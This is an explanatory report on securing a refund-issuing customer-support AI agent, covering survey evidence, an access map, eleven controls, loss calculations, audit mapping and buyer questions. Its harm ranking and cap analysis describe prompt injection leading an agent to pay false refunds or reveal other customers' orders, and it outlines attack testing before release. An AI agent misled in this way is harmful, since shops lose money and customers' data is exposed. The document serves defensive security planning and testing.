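A company can use the same evidence for several instruments. Dhiman proposes a single library of controls and records to support ISO 42001 certification, NIST's general framework for AI risk and the AI Act. His scheme is conceptual, and he hasn't yet tested it in long-term field studies. The idea is sensible for controls such as signature checks. A log showing that a server rejected an altered model would be relevant to MDS-09 in the CSA's matrix, ETSI's provision on hashes and the reference to model poisoning in Article 15 of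 the AI Act.

Dhiman warns that certificates don't transfer in the same way. A company with an ISO 42001 certificate would still have to show that its high-risk system meets Article 15, because the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and the law covers the system it sells. Declaring a system compliant with Article 15 wouldn't earn the company an ISO certificate either.

None of the provisions above sets a maximum attack success rate. NIST's draft quality metrics come closest, since they would have the company choose a threshold and withhold any model that fails to meet it. For an agent that issues refunds, the buyer may have to write a maximum rate into the contract.

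## A control programme for a customer-support agent

Most companies that use AI seem to have few security controls designed for it. Published figures vary widely, partly because researchers ask different people different questions, and partly because many sponsors sell products meant to fix the problem.

### What organisations do now

The best general figures come from the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), which covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 31 percent were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of that group, 24 percent had security practices for AI and 31 percent had no plans to introduce any. The two ministries describe another 38 percent as planning to introduce them within a year, but the answer these firms chose was that they "may implement" such practices (*Cyber security breaches survey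 2025/2026 technical report*).

The question about "specific cyber security practices or processes" for the risks of using AI went both to current users and to firms that were only considering AI and had little to secure yet. Current users made up about two thirds of the group. Even if every firm with such practices was a current user, only about 35 percent of current users had them.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 64 percent of organisations assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Of all respondents, 40 percent review the tools periodically and 24 percent do so only once. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the sample was 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector security leaders in 92 countries, so it probably leans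 toward large organisations. The Forum produced the report with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services. The Forum asked whether the organisation had "a process in place", which could mean a short supplier questionnaire.

Neither survey covered whether anyone had tested an AI product by attacking it. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for such tests in the public files of 157 popular open-source agent projects. They found ordinary software tests in 137 projects and some kind of security test in 95, but tests for prompt injection or similar attacks in only eight (5.1 percent). Reading the files avoids relying on developers' claims, but some projects may run attack tests privately, and commercial suppliers may do better.

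Permission limits were far more common in the same projects. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, 103 had a sandbox and 98 had rules about permitted actions. The researchers recorded only that these controls existed, not whether they worked.

Evidence on model provenance checks is more limited. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of such checks in common code patterns. They also found that a flagged model could persist in software packages, derived models and finished applications, and they could trace it only by combining several unconnected data sources.

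Most figures on agent inventories come from surveys of security professionals. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) reports that 21 percent of organisations keep a real-time registry of their agents, 32 percent have less current records and 8 percent have none. Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, commissioned another CSA survey, of 418 people. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports that 68 percent of them claimed strong visibility of their agents, yet 82 percent had discovered agents they didn't know about. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the governance software company AvePoint, reports that only 21.1 percent of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity. The 82 percent and 21.1 percent figures are compatible, because a company that once found an unknown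 agent may have a complete list today.

Surveys about permissions show similar contrasts. The security vendor Cequence and a research firm surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 94 percent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent gave agents least-privilege access. Okta, which sells identity software, asked security chiefs to rate statements such as "I know what my agents can do". Its *Global CISO Insights 2026* reports that fewer than half felt confident that they could identify all their agents or control what the agents connect to.

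A third of the 228 professionals in a January 2026 CSA survey didn't know how often their organisation replaced agents' credentials, according to Security Point Break (2026). These samples aren't typical of business in general. Only 15 percent of the 228 said their organisation had no agents in production (Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*), whereas 45 percent of the British businesses considered AI irrelevant to them.

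Survey sponsors with something to sell have a reason to publicise alarming numbers. The gap between confidence and practice is harder to dismiss, because the same respondents reported both in the Cequence and Token Security surveys. A supplier may be sure that its agent has the right permissions without ever having checked them.

### Mapping what the agent can reach

Our support company already has a SOC 2 report. Suppose it serves 50 online shops with about 10,000 customers each. Before choosing controls, the company needs to map the agent's components and what each one can access.

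| Part | What the map records | What an attacker could reach through it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tickets, orders, addresses and logs, with a mark on anything outsiders can write | Personal details, and a way to send the model instructions |
| Models | The hosted model's version; the downloaded input filter's revision and hash | Replies and tool calls at every shop |
| Packages | Every package in the product and in the process that builds it | Any secret on the same computer |
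| Tools | Order lookup, reply and refund, with the limits on each | One shop's money and its customers' details |
| Credentials | Each token's scopes, where it is stored and which programs can read it | All 50 shops, if the tokens are stored together |

An engineer could probably draft this in two days from the lock file, the payment settings and the token store. Someone else should then compare the draft with the running system, which tends to contain forgotten test accounts.

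The company can now rank the possible harms by how far each could spread:

1. Someone steals the stored tokens, as in the Drift case, and reads the records of up to 500,000 customers.
2. A malicious package copies the secrets and messages on a server, which may include those same tokens.
3. A misled agent reveals other customers' orders at one shop.
4. A misled agent pays false refunds at one shop.
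5. The agent gives customers wrong or offensive answers.

Prompt injection is the likely cause of the third and fourth harms but not of the first two. The harms are ranked by reach because the company can establish that by trying each credential, whereas it has no reliable estimates of likelihood yet. A ranking by likelihood might look quite different, since false refunds could be attempted every week and token theft might never happen. The company should revise the order once it has a few months of test results and incident records.

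### Eleven controls

The settings below are illustrations. A furniture shop would need a higher refund limit than a shop that sells phone cases.

| Control and illustrative setting | Owner | Enforcement point | Test | Evidence kept | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models, packages, tools and credentials | Head of engineering | Release process, which rejects unlisted parts | Compare the list with the running system every month | Dated lists and any differences | A new part or connection |
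| A separate identity for the agent at each shop, with access only to orders and refunds | Platform engineer | Order system and payment service | Try to export the customer list and refund another shop's order | Refused requests | A new tool or scope |
| Access tokens that expire after 15 minutes; a new refresh token at each use | Platform engineer | System that issues the tokens | Present an expired token; time a full revocation | Rejections and minutes taken | A new integration or suspected theft |
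| One customer per session; replies only to the address on file | Product engineer | Software that opens the session | Ask for another customer's order | Refused lookups | A change to session or reply code |
| At most $50 per unapproved refund and 20 refunds an hour per shop | Payments engineer | Refund service, outside the model | Request $51, then a 21st refund | Refusals with times | A change to the limits or refund code |
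| A person's approval above $50, or once a customer has received $100 in 30 days | Support manager | Refund service | Insert ten fake requests a month | Share that approvers catch | New approvers or a new approval screen |
| 300 attack attempts before release, with no forbidden refund or data leak | Security lead | Release process | Plant a known weakness and see whether the tests find it | Attempts, results and versions | A new model, instruction or tool, and every quarter |
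| Packages pinned by hash; a three-day wait for new releases | Build engineer | Package installer | Alter a hash and try to build | Failed build | A lock-file update or reported compromise |
| A fixed version of the hosted model; hash and signature checks on the filter | Build engineer | Program that requests or fetches the model | Change one byte in a test copy of the filter | Refused load | A new model version |
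| Outbound connections only to listed addresses | Platform engineer | Network outside the agent's server | Send a harmless file to an unlisted address | Blocked connection | A new outside service |
| An alert at 15 refunds an hour; a switch that stops all refunds | On-call engineer | Monitor and payment service | Stage an unannounced attack | Minutes to the alert and to the stop | An incident, or new staff or alert rules |

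In most of the tests, testers attempt something the control should prevent, because a correct entry on a settings page doesn't prove the limit works. They should also try every route to the same action. In 152 of the 157 projects Dai and colleagues examined, an agent had several routes to similar powers, so a control on one might not cover another. At the support company, refunds might start from a ticket, an overnight batch job or a staff screen. If the $50 limit is in the code that handles tickets, the batch job could bypass it. Putting the limit in the refund service covers all three.

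The same reasoning applies to the downloaded filter. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes the program that downloads a model to the server as the accepted place to enforce security checks. A check there runs every time a server fetches the filter, so it doesn't depend on a developer remembering to run it on a laptop.

The company may not be able to choose the token lifetime, since each shop's order system issues the tokens. If a system offers only tokens that last a month, the company can store them separately from its other secrets and arrange for the order system to accept them only from the company's servers.

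A pass mark of zero successes in 300 attempts is strict. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the agent would pass only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The mark is still achievable because the testers count forbidden refunds and leaks, not every occasion on which the model is misled. A forbidden refund request that the refund service rejects counts as a failed attack.

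The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) lists new models, regulatory changes and security incidents as triggers for an unscheduled assessment. The support company should also reassess the agent whenever its instructions are edited. The guidelines also call for assessors who are independent of the team that built the system. A company with three engineers can't fully manage that, but it can have each engineer test a colleague's controls and hire an outside assessor once a year.

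### What the refund cap limits, and what it doesn't

Suppose an attacker finds wording that reliably gets the agent to pay false refunds at one shop, and nobody notices for four hours. The cap limits the direct loss to:

$50 per refund × 20 refunds an hour × 4 hours = $4,000

Actual losses should be lower than this maximum, because honest customers would use part of the allowance and the alert at 15 refunds should bring someone to look within the first hour. A shop paying 80 refunds a day averages fewer than four an hour, so the cap leaves room for normal business.

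If the software restarts its refund count on the hour, an attack from 9:30 to 13:30 can use five hourly allowances, which raises the maximum loss to $5,000. Counting the refunds in the previous 60 minutes avoids this. Nights and weekends matter more than the counting method, because an attack that goes unnoticed for 12 hours could cost $12,000. The company might lower the limit to five refunds an hour overnight, which would reduce that maximum to $3,000.

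The limit applies to each shop separately, but wording that works at one may work at all 50, so the combined loss could reach $200,000 in four hours. An overall limit of 400 refunds an hour would reduce that maximum to $80,000. The 50 shops together average about 167 refunds an hour, so the overall limit would still allow for hours twice as busy.

The cap does nothing about several other losses:

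- Refunds above $50 that a deceived or inattentive person approves.
- Refunds requested directly from the payment service with a stolen token, unless that service enforces its own limit.
- Customer data, which an attacker can take without any refund. A separate limit of 100 order lookups an hour would restrict a four-hour theft to 400 orders.
- False promises in the agent's replies, which a shop may feel obliged to honour.
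- The cost of investigating the attack, informing customers and handling honest refunds that the cap delayed.

The data theft could easily cost more than $4,000, so a company that fixed only the refund tool would have addressed the fourth harm on its list but not the first three.

### Adding the controls to SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Without waiting for new criteria, the company can state the refund limits in its SOC 2 system description and promise shops in the contract that the agent will never pay more than $50 without approval.

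A control worded as "Management monitors refunds for unusual activity" would let an auditor accept a monthly meeting as evidence. The table suggests wording that is easier to test. Its mappings to SOC 2 criteria and Annex A are interpretations.

| Control | SOC 2 | Annex A | Wording that an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | CC6.1, PI1.3 | A.8.26 | The refund service rejects any refund above $50 that a named person has not approved |
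| Attack tests | CC7.1, CC8.1 | A.8.29 | No version goes live until it has resisted 300 recorded attack attempts |
| Token revocation | CC6.1, CC7.4 | A.5.17, A.5.18 | Staff can cancel all of a shop's tokens within 15 minutes and rehearse this every quarter |
| Pinned packages | CC8.1 | A.8.19, A.8.32 | Servers install only packages whose hashes match the approved lock file |

The auditor could test the first control on every refund instead of a sample of 25. The 50 shops pay about 1.46 million refunds a year, and one database query could find every refund above $50 that lacks an approval. The auditor would still have to confirm that the query and the data were complete.

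SOC 2 descriptions also list controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate. Here, each shop has to appoint someone to approve large refunds and tell the company when that person leaves. A shop that skips this part of the report may not realise that the approval control depends on its own staff. The company should introduce the new controls before the next Type II period begins, so that the auditor can test them for the whole period.

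Under ISO 27001, the company would add false refunds and token theft to its risk assessment and list the chosen controls in its Statement of Applicability. The refund limit could appear under A.8.26 (application security requirements) or as a custom control. The loss calculation also helps here, because the risk owner can judge "up to $4,000 per shop in four hours" much more easily than a rating of "medium".

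### Questions a buyer should ask

Many shops won't ask for any of this. In the British survey, 15 percent of businesses had formally reviewed the security risks of their immediate suppliers, from 12 percent of the smallest firms to 48 percent of large ones. But the share of large firms that required suppliers to hold some security certificate rose from 21 to 41 percent in a year, according to DSIT and the Home Office. Small shops may never change the settings they receive, so the company should ship the agent with low limits and let shops raise them.

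A buyer who does ask should request evidence, because "Do you apply least privilege?" invites the confident answers that the surveys recorded. These questions are harder to answer without having done the work:

- Which tools can the agent call, and what is the largest refund it can pay alone? Can you show us the system refusing a larger one?
- Where do you store our tokens, and which people and programs can read them?
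- Can we cancel the agent's access ourselves, and how long does that take?
- How many attacks did your last test attempt, how many succeeded, and could the testers adapt after a failure?
- What have you changed in the model, instructions or tools since that test?
- If researchers reported a malicious package today, how quickly could you tell us whether you had installed it?
- When did your staff last rehearse stopping the agent, and how long did it take?
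- Which of these controls did your SOC 2 auditor test, and which belong to companies that the report leaves out?
- Who pays for a false refund?

Okta's *Survey* of enterprise customers shows buyers' interest in the first three. Respondents ranked too much access as their second-highest security concern, and Okta recommends that suppliers offer task-specific permissions and one place to cancel an agent's access. Okta sells products for both, but the advice fits what went wrong at Drift.

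A buyer should also ask what happens when the agent exceeds its permissions, because a log entry is a weak response when the action is a payment. In the Token Security survey, 38 percent of respondents said their organisation required human approval in such cases, 24 percent said it required a log entry and only 11 percent said it blocked the action automatically, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

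### Cost and order of adoption for a small company

A company with a dozen employees can't introduce eleven controls at once. The figures below are rough illustrations, not market prices, and assume that an engineer's day costs $800.

1. **Limit the damage (8 days, $6,400).** Draw up the inventory, cancel unused credentials, give the agent its own identity, and install the refund limits and the off switch. These measures help whether the cause is an attacker, a bad package or an ordinary mistake by the model.
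2. **Secure the build and the servers (5 days, $4,000).** Pin packages and models, shorten token lifetimes where possible and restrict outbound connections. The company's existing SOC 2 controls on access and changes should cover part of this work.
3. **Separate customers and add human checks (7 days, $5,600).** Limit each session to one customer, build the approval screen and set the alerts.
4. **Automate the attack tests (6 days, $4,800).** Once the tests exist, each run is cheap. If an attempt costs 10 cents in model fees, 300 cost $30, so the company can afford to repeat them after every change to the instructions.
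5. **Hire outside testers ($15,000 a year).** They are more likely to find routes that the company's own engineers overlooked.

The first year would cost about $35,800, not counting the time shops spend on approvals. If 20 of a shop's 80 daily refunds exceed $50 and each takes two minutes to check, its staff would spend 40 minutes a day on them.

It makes sense to limit the refund tool and the stored tokens before testing the agent, because the company already knows that these can do the most damage and can limit both in under two weeks. Testing first would be sensible for an agent whose tools are still unclear, since the results would show which limits it needs. There is also some evidence that familiar security work can do much to protect agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 tests of commercial agent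 products by IBM researchers, who argue that many weaknesses in agents belong to classes long known from older systems.

The company can seek a certificate such as AIUC-1 after these five steps, when a large customer asks for one and the company has results to show. If the company can't complete the first three steps before launch, it can release the agent without the refund tool. The agent would draft each refund for the shop's staff to issue, and the company could add the tool later.
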